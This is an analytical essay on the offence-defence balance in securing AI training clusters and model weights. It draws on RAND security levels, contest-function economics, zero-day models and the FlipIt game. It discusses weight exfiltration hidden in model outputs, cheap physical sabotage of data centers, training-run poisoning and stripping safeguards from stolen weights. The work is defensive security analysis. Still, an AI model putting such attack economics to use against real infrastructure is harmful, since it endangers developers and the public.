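# Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in securing AI training infrastructure

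## What has to be protected, from whom, and what an advantage means

Securing AI training infrastructure means protecting the data centers where companies train large AI models, and the models themselves, from theft, sabotage and capture. Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored as a file. Anyone who has that file, knows the model's architecture (the structure of the calculation that uses the weights) and has enough computing power can run the model just as its makers do.

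Companies have always had a commercial reason to guard model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, supplied much of the field's vocabulary and added a public reason, which is that future models may pose risks to national security. The list of likely attackers therefore has to run from hobbyists to the intelligence services of large states. Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends a good deal on the asset, the attacker and the kind of harm, and two people who disagree about the balance may be thinking of different ones.

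### Where the weights live

A training cluster links hundreds of thousands of AI chips so that they work as one machine, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the think tank IAPS. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides such a data center into four zones. In the computing zone, the chips keep the model's weights in fast memory next to them and constantly exchange gradients, the corrections that training computes at each step. The storage zone holds the training data and saved copies of the model. The access zone connects the center to the outside and passes users' requests to the model. Administrators configure and monitor the machines from the management zone. The draft leaves the power supply, cooling, building and staff to a separate effort, but a saboteur has good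 reason to study them too.

While training runs, the weights change at every step, and an intruder who can alter the data or the software can spoil the model without causing any visible failure. Accidental hardware failures also do damage. In clusters of this size they happen daily and sometimes hourly, Guo and Tomlinson write, and the failure of one node can halt a run of several weeks. Operators therefore save frequent checkpoints, copies of the half-trained weights from which they can restart. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint is both a means of recovery and a portable version of the model. An operator who keeps many checkpoints in many places recovers faster from sabotage but gives a thief more targets.

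After training, the weights are copied to other systems. RAND counted five settings in which a company has to protect them: training, research such as further tuning, the company's own internal use, service to the public over the internet, and installation at another organisation that runs the model independently. A copy can leak from any of these. A company could in principle cut a training cluster off from the outside world, but to earn money from a public service it has to accept requests from people it doesn't know.

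Destroying the weights is harder than copying them, because the owner can restore them from a spare copy elsewhere. Damage to the cluster is harder to undo, because chips, power transformers and cooling equipment can't be restored from a backup. The management systems are a weak point for every kind of attack. They include small controllers on each server's main board that keep working when the server is off, and the Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise there can spread across the whole cluster.

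### Attractive to steal, awkward to carry

Model weights are attractive to thieves mostly because a model costs far more to train than to run. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. It estimated that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Besides the weights, a thief needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal.

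A thief can also use the model without the developer's restrictions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many safeguards are built into the weights, so anyone who has the file can remove them before passing the model on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that such a person would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that push developers towards caution.

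The size of the weights, however, helps defenders. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and IAPS calls them "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise them or read them out over the telephone, and it is difficult to move so much data out of a building unnoticed. RAND adds that most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file, so a company can put the weights behind an interface that returns the model's answers without exposing the weights.

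The file's size protects it only while it stays where it is meant to be stored. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentioned that weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' own laptops, and someone can carry a laptop out of the building.

Algorithmic know-how has no such protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the study of weights, defines it as the techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Some of it fills tens of thousands of lines of code. But the attention mechanism, a central part of the transformer architecture behind today's language models, is compact enough that experts at the study's workshop thought an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Know-how is found in documents, on screens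 and in people's heads, and the workshop's participants worried most about spies who target people.

Weights and know-how are also worth different things to different thieves. Stolen weights can be used immediately, but know-how is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. For that person, it can also improve every later model. A criminal gang would presumably take the weights, while a state with large clusters of its own might prefer the know-how. So we can infer little about whether a company can keep its lead from evidence that it guards its weights well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow that a company might reasonably protect its weights against state attackers and its know-how only against opportunists.

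### Theft, sabotage and seizure

Theft copies the weights or the know-how. To steal weights, an attacker has to break in and then get the data out, so a defender who fails to prevent the break-in can still prevent the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who has already broken into the server and can read the unencrypted weights. Because the defender inspects all outgoing traffic, the attacker has to smuggle the weights out by hiding pieces of the file in the model's ordinary answers to users. If the smuggling succeeds, the loss is permanent, and the owner, who still has the original, may not know it was copied.

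Sabotage corrupts or halts the work. The attacker needs a way in or a weapon but doesn't have to get any data out, so a cap on outgoing data doesn't prevent it. The starkest estimate comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which toured a data center with former special forces operators. One operator judged that a strike costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The center's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months, perhaps a year. The report combines these estimates into a scenario in which an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 puts a $2 billion facility out of action for over six months.

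Nobody has tested this, and outsiders cannot check the figure because the operator is unnamed and the method is redacted. The same pages report another operator's view that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack. Still, attacks on data centers that require no digital access do happen. *Datacenters Are America's National Security Blunder Vulnerable to Small Drones*, a blog post on flyingpenguin, reports that Iranian drones struck Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Quiet sabotage, such as poisoning a training run so that the model comes out subtly worse, requires access and continued concealment, which makes it more like theft than like a drone strike.

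Seizure means taking lasting control of the machines themselves, so a raider who holds a building just long enough to carry off the storage devices has committed theft by force. An armed force that captured a cluster intact would need electricity, cooling, spare parts and people who know the system, and the former owner's allies could withhold several of these. Parts fail every day, and *America's Superintelligence Project* notes that data centers constantly need new components for maintenance and replacement, many of them critical and on back-order for years. This suggests that holding the cluster would get harder over time, which favors the owner, at least if the captor has no supply chain of its own. This is an inference from how the machines wear out, and it has received less scrutiny than weight theft. RAND includes armed break-in and military takeover among its 38 attack vectors, the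 routes by which an attacker gets closer to the target, but only as ways to reach the weights.

The same data center may therefore be strong against a thief, weak against a saboteur and of little use to an occupier.

### Five grades of attacker and of defence

RAND's operational capacity scale, OC1 to OC5, rates attacks by the resources behind them. It rates operations rather than actors because the same state can put few or many resources into an operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in July 2026.

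| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Professional hackers on low-priority work |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
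| OC4 | 100 people across several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state powers such as legal cover | Leading state hacking groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades | The few top priorities of the strongest states |

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the attacker categories, OC1 to OC5, so a system at SL3 can probably stop OC3 operations. RAND's wording is weaker for SL5. Systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, or most of them, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. RAND gives a benchmark list of controls for each level, which at SL5 includes keeping the weights on a completely isolated network.

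The scale is convenient but obscures several differences between attackers. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3. OC3 includes both a gang of ten and a single unhappy researcher with a valid pass and almost no money, because RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar investment. The budgets also cover only the specific operation. A state can reuse tools it has already built for other purposes at little extra cost, so $10 million at OC4 buys far more than a newcomer could get for the same sum.

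Headcount may also be becoming a less useful measure of attackers. Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 study, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with few resources, and one person directing many capable AI agents has no obvious place in a table that counts people. Finally, RAND designed both scales for theft, so a high security level doesn't guarantee that the cooling plant would survive an explosion.

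### Three ways to state an advantage

One measure of advantage is the **chance of success at given budgets**. Let *p*(*A*, *D*) be the probability that an attacker who spends *A* succeeds against a defender who spends *D*. The attacker has the advantage if *p* stays high even when *A* is a small fraction of *D*. RAND's levels are close to this measure, but they describe the attacker in dollars and the defender in controls, so comparing the two budgets requires pricing the controls. It also matters whether *p* refers to one attempt or to many. RAND's feasibility scores, which are its experts' ratings of each attack vector, apply to a single operation. An attacker with a 10 percent chance per attempt has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

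The **cost-exchange ratio** divides what an attack costs the attacker by what it costs the defender to stop it or repair the damage. A value below one favours the attacker. The ratio depends heavily on which of the defender's costs is counted. In the Gladstone example, a $30,000 strike idles a $2 billion facility for six months. If the facility has a working life of five years (an assumption made here for the arithmetic), the idle time wastes about $200 million, and the ratio against repair is roughly 1 to 7,000 even before adding the bill for the repairs themselves. The ratio against prevention could be quite different, because cheap additions might stop the cheapest attacks. A builder would want this second ratio, but it remains unknown because the estimate was published without a price for those additions.

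The third measure is **how long a defence delays an attacker**. For theft, this is mainly the size of the file divided by the rate at which data can leave. At 100 kilobytes per second, one terabyte takes nearly four months to steal, or under twelve days if the thief first compresses the file to a tenth of its size. The delay gives the defender longer to notice the leak and close it, and the stolen model loses value in the meantime. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace holds, a thief who is delayed by eight months gets a model that a rival could by then train with half the computing power.

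For sabotage, the time measure is how long the defender is delayed, and it can point to a different conclusion than the cost ratio. A $30,000 attack that stops a training run for two days before the operators restart from a checkpoint may have an excellent cost ratio for the attacker but almost no effect on who finishes first.

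## Models of a single contest between unequal budgets

Much of the vocabulary for comparing attack with defence comes from the study of war. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the central idea in a 1978 article that *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) calls foundational. Jervis compared what each side gets for its spending and asked how much a side gains by striking first. Later writers have mostly used the spending comparison, which is also the relevant one here because the owner of a data center isn't deciding whether to attack first.

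People have since used the phrase "offence-defence balance" for several other things, including how much damage an attack does and how hard it is to carry out. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists these meanings and concludes that working out which side is ahead is probably not very useful, because policy should push towards defence either way. That may be right for cyberspace as a whole, but a company with a limited security budget still has to know which attacks it can hope to stop.

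Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, defines the offence-defence balance as the benefit of attack minus its cost, relative to the benefit of defence minus its cost. An operation can therefore cost the attacker more than the defender and still be worth mounting. She argues that this was true of Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Similarly, if stealing a model's weights would save a state $1 billion, the theft would be worth $100 million to attempt, even if the company could have prevented it for $20 million.

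Slayton argues that each side's costs depend on how complicated its goal is and how well its organisation manages complicated technology. She attributes most failures of cyber defence to poor management and most successful attacks to simpler goals. Breaking into a network is simpler than making a machine misbehave in a precise way, which also requires the attacker to understand the physical process. Engineers often pass that knowledge on without writing it down. By the same reasoning, copying a model's weights should be easier than making a training run go subtly wrong. In a reply to a reviewer on the scholarly forum ISSF, Slayton adds that the balance is specific to each pair of adversaries. An AI company might therefore have the advantage over one state but not over another with the same budget.

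### Resources and balance are separate quantities

Economists who study conflict use a contest function, a formula that turns two budgets into a probability. A common form is:

P(attack succeeds) = aᵐ / (aᵐ + k·dᵐ)

Here *a* is the attacker's budget and *d* the defender's. The exponent *m* describes how strongly spending affects the outcome, and *k* is the defender's built-in advantage, which might come from knowing the system better or being able to shut off an account. With *k* = 1, equal budgets give both sides an even chance of winning.

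If *m* = 1 and the attacker spends ten times as much as the defender, the attack succeeds 91 percent of the time (10 in 11) when *k* = 1, but only 50 percent of the time (10 in 20) when *k* = 10. Evidence that a state can outspend an AI company is therefore not enough to determine the balance between attack and defense, which depends on *k* and *m*.

| How strongly spending matters (*m*) | Success with ten times the budget, *k* = 1 | Success with ten times the budget, *k* = 10 | Budget advantage needed for even odds, *k* = 10 |
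|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 24% | 100 times |
| 1 | 91% | 50% | 10 times |
| 2 | 99% | 91% | About 3 times |

The exponent *m* matters as much as the built-in advantage. When *m* is low, adding people and money helps an attacker little, and even a state may struggle. When *m* is high, the richer side nearly always wins, so a company would usually lose to a state but beat a hobbyist.

Van Evera, another theorist of war, suggested two measures of the balance that do not depend on the actual budgets. One is the attacker's chance of success against a defender with comparable resources, which is 9 percent if *k* = 10 and *m* = 1. The other is the resource advantage an attacker needs for a given chance of success. The last column of the table shows the advantage needed for an even chance.

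Nobody has measured *k* or *m* for an AI data center, so these percentages only illustrate how the quantities are related. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026), which uses a contest function of the same family to study AI in cybersecurity, treats *a* and *d* as levels of effort rather than budgets and converts money into effort in a separate step. That conversion matters most when the attacker is a state.

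### What one more attack costs a state

Analysts often estimate how feasible an attack is by adding up the price of its parts. RAND gives the example of a $500,000 estimate for buying or developing an exploit that lets an outsider run code through the Chrome browser. RAND objects that this method overstates what one more attack costs a state that already owns the tools.

RAND collected figures that suggest how large these existing stocks may be. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020 and $2.6 billion more to training. North Korea allegedly invests between $400 million and $800 million in its own. These are rough figures for whole programmes, and most of the money is spent on targets unrelated to AI. But a good part of what it buys would presumably also work against an AI company.

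Suppose a state spends $10 million on an operation that also uses existing tools and access, which would cost a newcomer $190 million to build. The defender spends $200 million, and *k* and *m* both equal 1. The contest function gives the attacker about a 5 percent chance of success if an analyst enters only the $10 million, and 50 percent if the analyst enters the full $200 million. The lower figure measures the two sides differently, because it counts everything the defender has built but only the attacker's new spending.

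Reusing attack tools has limits, though. A secret flaw loses most of its value once a victim discovers it and the software's maker repairs it, so a state that uses a rare tool against an AI company risks losing it for other targets. A stock of tools also helps most against widely used products, such as browsers and office software. An attacker who wants to interfere with a company's own training software, or with the cooling of a particular building, has to do much of the work afresh. Reuse therefore probably saves a state the most when it is first breaking into a company and the least when it is attempting precise sabotage. Defenders benefit from reuse too, since a large cloud company can spread the cost of its security team over thousands of customers.

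### Many routes in, several layers to cross

A model with a single value of *k* represents the data center as having only one way in, but RAND lists 38 attack vectors and warns that strong security against one category of attack doesn't protect a company from the others. If any one route is enough to reach the weights, the company is only as safe as its worst-protected route. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term gap exploitation for the attacker's strategy of concentrating on points where the defender has provided relatively little cover.

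Splitting a budget across several routes can greatly weaken a defense. Under the contest function, with equal budgets, *k* = 10 and *m* = 1, an attack on a single route succeeds 9 percent of the time. If there are ten routes, and the defender divides the budget equally among them while the attacker spends everything on one, the success rate rises to 50 percent. With only one route, the attacker would need ten times the defender's budget to reach the same rate.

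AI may make this worse. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) points out that the strongest AI capabilities increasingly need a lot of computation to run. Defenders may not be able to afford to use them across everything they have to protect, while attackers can still afford to use them against one part of it.

How much a defender loses by spreading out depends on whether detecting an attack on one route helps to protect the others. Bono studied this by varying how far a warning from one part of a system improves detection in another. When warnings carry over fully, the number of routes doesn't affect the relative effectiveness of attack and defence. When they don't carry over at all and the defender's attention is fully divided, protection per route approaches zero as the number of routes grows. These results come from a mathematical model, and Bono offers no measurements. They imply that if the people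 who guard the weights hear at once that someone has stolen an employee's password, the attacker has less to gain from entering through the office network. Bono notes an exception for attacks through a supplier, where shared warnings can't stop the original compromise and can only help to catch what the attacker does next.

Layers of defence have the opposite effect, because the attacker has to get through all of them. Suppose the weights sit behind five layers, and each stops half of the attacks that reach it. If the layers are independent, about 3 percent of attacks (one half to the fifth power) get through all five. This is the argument for using several layers, which security engineers call defence in depth.

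That calculation assumes that the layers are independent. If all five trust the same administrator account, and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of capturing it, the attacker succeeds in that 10 percent of cases and in 3 percent of the rest, or nearly 13 percent overall. Adding five more layers of the same kind would reduce the figure only to about 10 percent, because an attacker with the account bypasses those too. The company would gain more by halving the chance that the account is captured, which would reduce the figure to 8 percent.

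Obvious candidates for such a flaw in AI clusters include the controllers that manage each server and a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine. A thief who finds the second copy can steal it without getting through the layers of defense around the first.

Independence can also fail without any flaw in the system if attackers differ in skill. A layer that stops half of all attackers may stop the less skilled half. If the skilled half can pass every other layer too, five such layers let through 50 percent of attackers, rather than the 3 percent expected under independence. Testing each layer against ordinary criminals would not reveal this. For a company worried about state attackers, the relevant figure is how often each layer stops an attacker who has already beaten the previous ones.

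### How much a company should spend

The contest function takes the defender's budget as given. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how large that budget should be. A firm's expected loss is the chance of an attack, times the chance that it succeeds, times the money the firm would then lose. Spending on security reduces the chance that an attack succeeds, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the dollar before. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar. For two broad classes of curves linking spending to risk, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best budget is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss before any of this spending, and it is usually well below that.

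A company that faces a 30 percent yearly risk of losing $10 billion has an expected loss of $3 billion a year. By this rule, it should spend at most about $1.1 billion a year to prevent it.

A simple curve shows where the 37 percent comes from. Suppose security comes in blocks of equal price, and each block the firm buys divides the remaining risk by *e*. If a block costs $200 million, the firm in the example does best by spending about $540 million, which lowers the yearly risk from 30 percent to 2 percent. If a block costs $1.1 billion, it does best by buying exactly one, which brings its spending to the 37 percent ceiling and leaves a yearly risk of 11 percent. If a block costs more than $3 billion, the firm should buy nothing. Gordon and Loeb similarly found that, under some assumptions, extremely vulnerable information isn't worth defending.

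A company that spends close to the ceiling may therefore be in a bad position, since it spends that much because each dollar buys little security. The rule also doesn't show how safe the company ends up. Accepting an 11 percent yearly chance of losing the weights could be the right choice for its shareholders.

The ceiling is less general than it first looked. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it held for every curve that met their conditions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, which departed considerably from the original assumptions, and gives others that stay much closer to them. Willemson's curves describe a threat that a firm can remove completely, or almost completely, at a finite price. Under the original conditions, optimal spending can approach 50 percent of the expected loss. If the curve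 can be slightly less smooth, optimal spending can approach 100 percent.

In the $10 billion example, that moves the ceiling from $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion or even $3 billion. The counterexamples could matter for AI companies because some strong protections are hard to buy in small pieces. For example, taking a cluster off all outside networks does little good until the last connection is gone. Willemson doesn't claim that any of these curves, or Gordon and Loeb's, matches a real system. Someone would have to measure how risk falls with spending at an AI company before either percentage could guide a budget.

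A more serious weakness of Gordon and Loeb's model is that the attacker doesn't respond when the firm improves its defences. Bono's attacker does respond, and uses AI both to make attacks stronger in general and to weaken the defences the firm has installed, for instance by finding ways around a detector. The second effect grows with the firm's spending, because there is more for the attacker to weaken. Bono finds that as the defence gets stronger, the attacker's best response is to invest more at first, and then less once the defence is strong enough. If the attacker is very effective at weakening defences, it doesn't cut its investment, and both sides settle into heavy spending.

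Adaptation of this kind raises the amount a firm should spend in Bono's model, as it does in the example with $200 million blocks. If attackers adapt so well that each dollar of defence is half as effective, the firm should spend about $810 million instead of $540 million, and its remaining risk still rises from 2 percent to 4 percent. But if defence becomes ineffective enough, the firm should spend less and eventually nothing.

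### Losses the company does not bear

Gordon and Loeb wrote that their model was not intended for national or public assets, or for losses that could be catastrophic. It covers only the firm's own financial losses. It is therefore a poor fit for AI model weights, whose theft could also harm people with no stake in the firm.

Suppose that the theft that costs the company $10 billion would also cost the public $40 billion, and that security again comes in blocks of $200 million. Counting only its own loss, the company spends $540 million and leaves a 2 percent risk. If the public's loss were counted too, the best amount to spend would be about $860 million, which leaves a 0.4 percent risk. The extra $320 million would reduce expected harm by $640 million a year for the public but only $160 million for the company, so a company following Gordon and Loeb's recommendation would not spend it. The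 $40 billion is invented, and the true figure could be much smaller or larger, but any harm to outsiders would lead such a company to spend less than is best for everyone. Governments that want more protection would have to require it or pay for it.

Earlier work by Gordon and others, which Bono cites, found that firms spend too little on security when breaches spread from one firm to another. But an attacker who can choose among several firms will target one with a large prize and weak protection, so one firm's private defences may send the attacker to a competitor. Bono conjectures from the structure of the model, without proving it, that firms could therefore spend too much on their own defences and too little on shared warnings that would help all of them.

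The weakest-link problem seems especially relevant to AI, where only a few companies have the most capable models. If three of them have models of similar ability, a state that wants one needs to steal only from the least protected. Better security at the other two protects their own investment but leaves the public about as exposed as before. The problem then affects the whole industry, and no single company can solve it by spending more.

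### When both sides spend more

Under the contest function above, the attacker's chance of success stays the same if both sides double their budgets. Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar assumption in a standard definition of the offence-defence balance, under which an attacker who needs $3 million to beat a $1 million defence would need $6 million to beat a $2 million one. They argue that this assumption is often wrong, and that growing investment on both sides tends to favour the attacker at first and the defender later.

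They illustrate the idea with a defender who builds a wall along a border. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall that covers all of it is much more than twice as useful. Their main cyber example concerns zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the software's makers and users. Both sides search for flaws. The defender repairs the ones it finds, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. When both sides search only a little, they are unlikely to find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws to use. But the number of flaws is finite, so the attacker runs out as the defender gets close to finding them all.

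For a system with 100 flaws, their formula gives the following numbers. In the right-hand column, the attacker puts in ten times the defender's effort, or enough to find all 100 flaws if that is less.

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days left to an attacker with equal effort | Zero-days left to an attacker with ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 5 | About 48 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
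| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

A defender facing an equal attacker becomes worse off until it has found half of the flaws. The richer attacker does far better at low levels of investment, but its advantage almost disappears at high levels. Once the defender has found 90 flaws, ten times the effort gains the attacker one extra zero-day. This is the most encouraging result in these models for a company facing a state, because a defender who can cover everything doesn't have to match the state's budget.

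Garfinkel and Dafoe measure success by the number of zero-days, but an attacker may need only one, so the defender may have to find every flaw. If each side has found 99 of the 100 flaws, there is a 99 percent chance that the attacker holds the one the defender missed, even though the expected number of zero-days is just under one. When a single flaw is enough, the defender gets almost all the benefit of further searching from finding the last few flaws. If layered defences force the attacker to combine several, the growing scarcity of flaws hinders the attacker much earlier.

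The model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search and that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's. The first assumption overstates the defender's chances, because engineers keep changing the software used to train models, which can introduce new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear. The second assumption may overstate the attacker's chances, because two sides using similar automated tools are more likely to find the same flaws, which the defender can repair. For that reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

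*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result helps only defenders who invest. It assumes that leading technology companies will, and its concern is with organisations that lag behind. An AI company may have to consider both kinds of organisation, since attackers can get in through its suppliers and contractors.

No one has located AI clusters on this curve, and different parts of a cluster probably lie at different places. The exits through which weights could leave are the best candidates for full coverage, because a company can reduce the number of programs and people that can read the weights until it is practical to check every one. The training software is much further from full coverage because it is large and always changing, so more searching by both sides could still help attackers. People are harder to place, because Garfinkel and Dafoe leave deception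 of employees to future work and a company can't search its staff for weaknesses and repair them as it can with code.

Defence against physical attack may never reach the point where increased spending by both sides favours the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a ship that defends itself with interceptor missiles. If interceptors hit 70 percent of the time and the ship fires one at each incoming missile, then on average three out of ten get through, or 30 out of 100. The ship therefore takes more hits as both arsenals grow, and it can't keep adding interceptors for each incoming missile because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but this is far from certain. A cooling plant is a fixed target that a few hits could disable, so if both sides spent more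 on this kind of contest, the owner would probably end up worse off.

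## Models of attrition: repeated attempts, repair and fading value

A contest function describes one attack, but most attackers can try again. According to a common saying in computer security, this favours them because the defender has to be right every time and the attacker has to succeed only once. A simple calculation seems to support this. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 of them has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

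Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. Suppose the 5 percent means that one company in twenty has a flaw that the attacker's method can exploit. The method never works against the other nineteen, so 20 attempts on the same company are no more likely to succeed than one. Real attackers vary their methods, so their true chance of success in 20 attempts is between 5 and 64 percent.

### What a failed attempt costs

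The 64 percent figure is also correct only if failures have no consequences for the attacker. A failed break-in can alert the defender, who then closes the route and looks for others like it. If an employee reports an attempted bribe, the company learns that someone is trying to recruit its staff, and the police may identify them. The table shows the chance of success within 20 attempts that each have a 5 percent chance of working, if every failure carries some risk of ending the campaign.

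| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Chance of success within 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 5% | 45% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% |

A failed attack can help the defender even if the campaign continues. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, discusses well-funded groups that run intrusion campaigns over several years. It argues that defenders who study each intrusion can make the next one less likely to succeed. If the first attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and each failure cuts the next attempt's chance by a fifth, the attacker has a 22 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. But attackers learn from failures too, and nobody has published figures on whether attackers or defenders learn faster at an AI company.

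Attackers can also lose their tools. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models how this risk affects when a state should use a secret flaw. It describes a tool by its stealth, which is its ability to stay undiscovered if the state uses it, and its persistence, which is its ability to stay undiscovered if the state doesn't (University of Michigan, *U-M researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack*). A state loses little by using a stealthy tool now. If the tool is persistent but easy to notice when used, the state does better to wait for a more important target.

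An attacker who has six such tools and loses one at each attempt gets six attempts. If each has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 26 percent. Losing a tool at every attempt is an extreme assumption. Threatpost reports that Axelrod and Iliev based their benchmark for stealth on earlier research, which found that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average. If the risk of discovery is constant, that average implies a risk of about 10 percent a month, so a careful attacker could use one tool many times before losing it. The figure is more than a decade old, and automated searches for flaws may have shortened the average since then.

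### The intruder also has to be right every time

In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Bejtlich (2009) argued that once an intruder is inside, the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intrusion to begin responding, which reverses the usual saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once. He added that the chance of discovery grows as the intruder spreads to more machines. If an intruder must take ten steps after breaking in to reach the weights, and each carries a 10 percent risk of discovery, the intruder has about a 35 percent chance of completing all ten undetected.

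The chance of detection also grows the longer a theft takes. In the earlier example, leaking a terabyte at 100 kilobytes per second takes 116 days, or under twelve with compression. If the defender has a 2 percent chance of noticing the leak on any given day, the thief finishes unnoticed about 10 percent of the time without compression and 79 percent of the time with it. So a limit on outgoing data is worth much more to a company that also watches its traffic.

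*Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), a later post on the TaoSecurity blog, concedes that short stays and small thefts are harder to detect, but counts both as good for the defence. That seems right for a file of several terabytes, but it is less reassuring for compact know-how or sabotage, where a brief intrusion can be enough. Detection also depends on what the security team can see, which Bejtlich notes is often outside its control because other departments own the machines.

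### FlipIt, a game about hidden control

Bejtlich's argument relies on the defender noticing something. In *FlipIt*, van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) asked what a defender should do when it may notice nothing. In their game, two players compete for one resource, such as a password, a server or a whole network. Either player can take control at any moment by making a move. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who held the resource only by moving. Each player's score is the fraction of time it has control, minus a fixed penalty for each move it makes.

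The defender moves by changing a password, replacing an encryption key or reinstalling a server from a clean copy. This uses resources whether or not an intruder was there. Each attacker move is a new break-in.

In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals from a random starting point. Let *k*₀ be the defender's cost per move and *k*₁ the attacker's, each measured as the length of control worth that much to the player. If the defender's moves cost less, neither side can improve its score when the defender moves every 2*k*₁ and the attacker every 2*k*₁²/*k*₀. Suppose a rebuild costs the defender one day's worth of control and a break-in costs the attacker four. The defender then rebuilds every 8 days and the attacker breaks in every 32. Each break-in lasts 4 days on average before a rebuild ends it, so the attacker has control an eighth of the time, which is just enough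 to cover its costs. With equal costs, each side has control half the time and both score zero. If a rebuild instead costs four days and a break-in one, the attacker has control seven-eighths of the time.

A defender who rebuilds slightly more often than every 8 days can make a rational attacker stop, because each break-in then brings less than 4 days of control on average, which is worth less than the break-in costs. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, shows that a better-informed attacker is harder to drive out. An attacker who learns at each break-in when the defender last rebuilt can work out a regular schedule and break in just after each rebuild. To make that attacker give up, the defender has to rebuild more often than every 4 days.

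A defender who can't keep up that pace should vary the intervals, since an informed attacker can use a predictable schedule to hold control almost all the time. Bowers and colleagues therefore criticise the common rule that passwords expire every 90 days. In their calculations for an informed attacker whose moves cost four times the defender's, a defender who waits a fixed period plus a random one between moves scores 0.85 out of 1. If the two sides' moves cost the same, that strategy scores only 0.15. An insider who leaks the maintenance schedule could presumably do as much damage as a predictable schedule does, and *BG-FlipIn* (2025) extends the game to include insiders.

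### Rotating keys and rebuilding a cluster

In practice, FlipIt suggests that defenders should make their own moves easy and the attacker's hard. Bowers and colleagues point to virtual machines, simulated computers that an operator can restore from a clean copy in a couple of minutes. They also suggest splitting a secret across several servers, which multiplies the effort of an attack because the attacker has to capture all of them. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes *FlipThem* as an extension of the game to several resources that covers both this case and the case where capturing any one resource is enough. For example, an attacker needs every piece of a key split among five servers, but only one of five full copies of a model's weights.

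AI companies can probably replace keys and passwords often without much difficulty. Rebuilding the machines in a cluster is harder, because it interrupts a training run that needs them all working together. The operator could rebuild them in batches or during the stoppages that hardware failures cause anyway.

The rebuild also has to remove the intruder. Van Dijk and colleagues describe a variant in which reinstalling the software recovers a machine from an attacker who used a zero-day, but patching it doesn't. An intruder in the small controllers on the servers' main boards might survive even a reinstallation, in which case the defender's effort is wasted.

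State attackers may be hard to drive out at any realistic pace of rebuilding, because costs in the game are relative to the value of control, and a state may value control very highly. If a break-in costs $10 million and a day inside the cluster is worth $1 million to the state, the defender has to rebuild more often than every 20 days to make an uninformed attacker give up. If a day inside is worth $10 million, the limit falls to 2 days.

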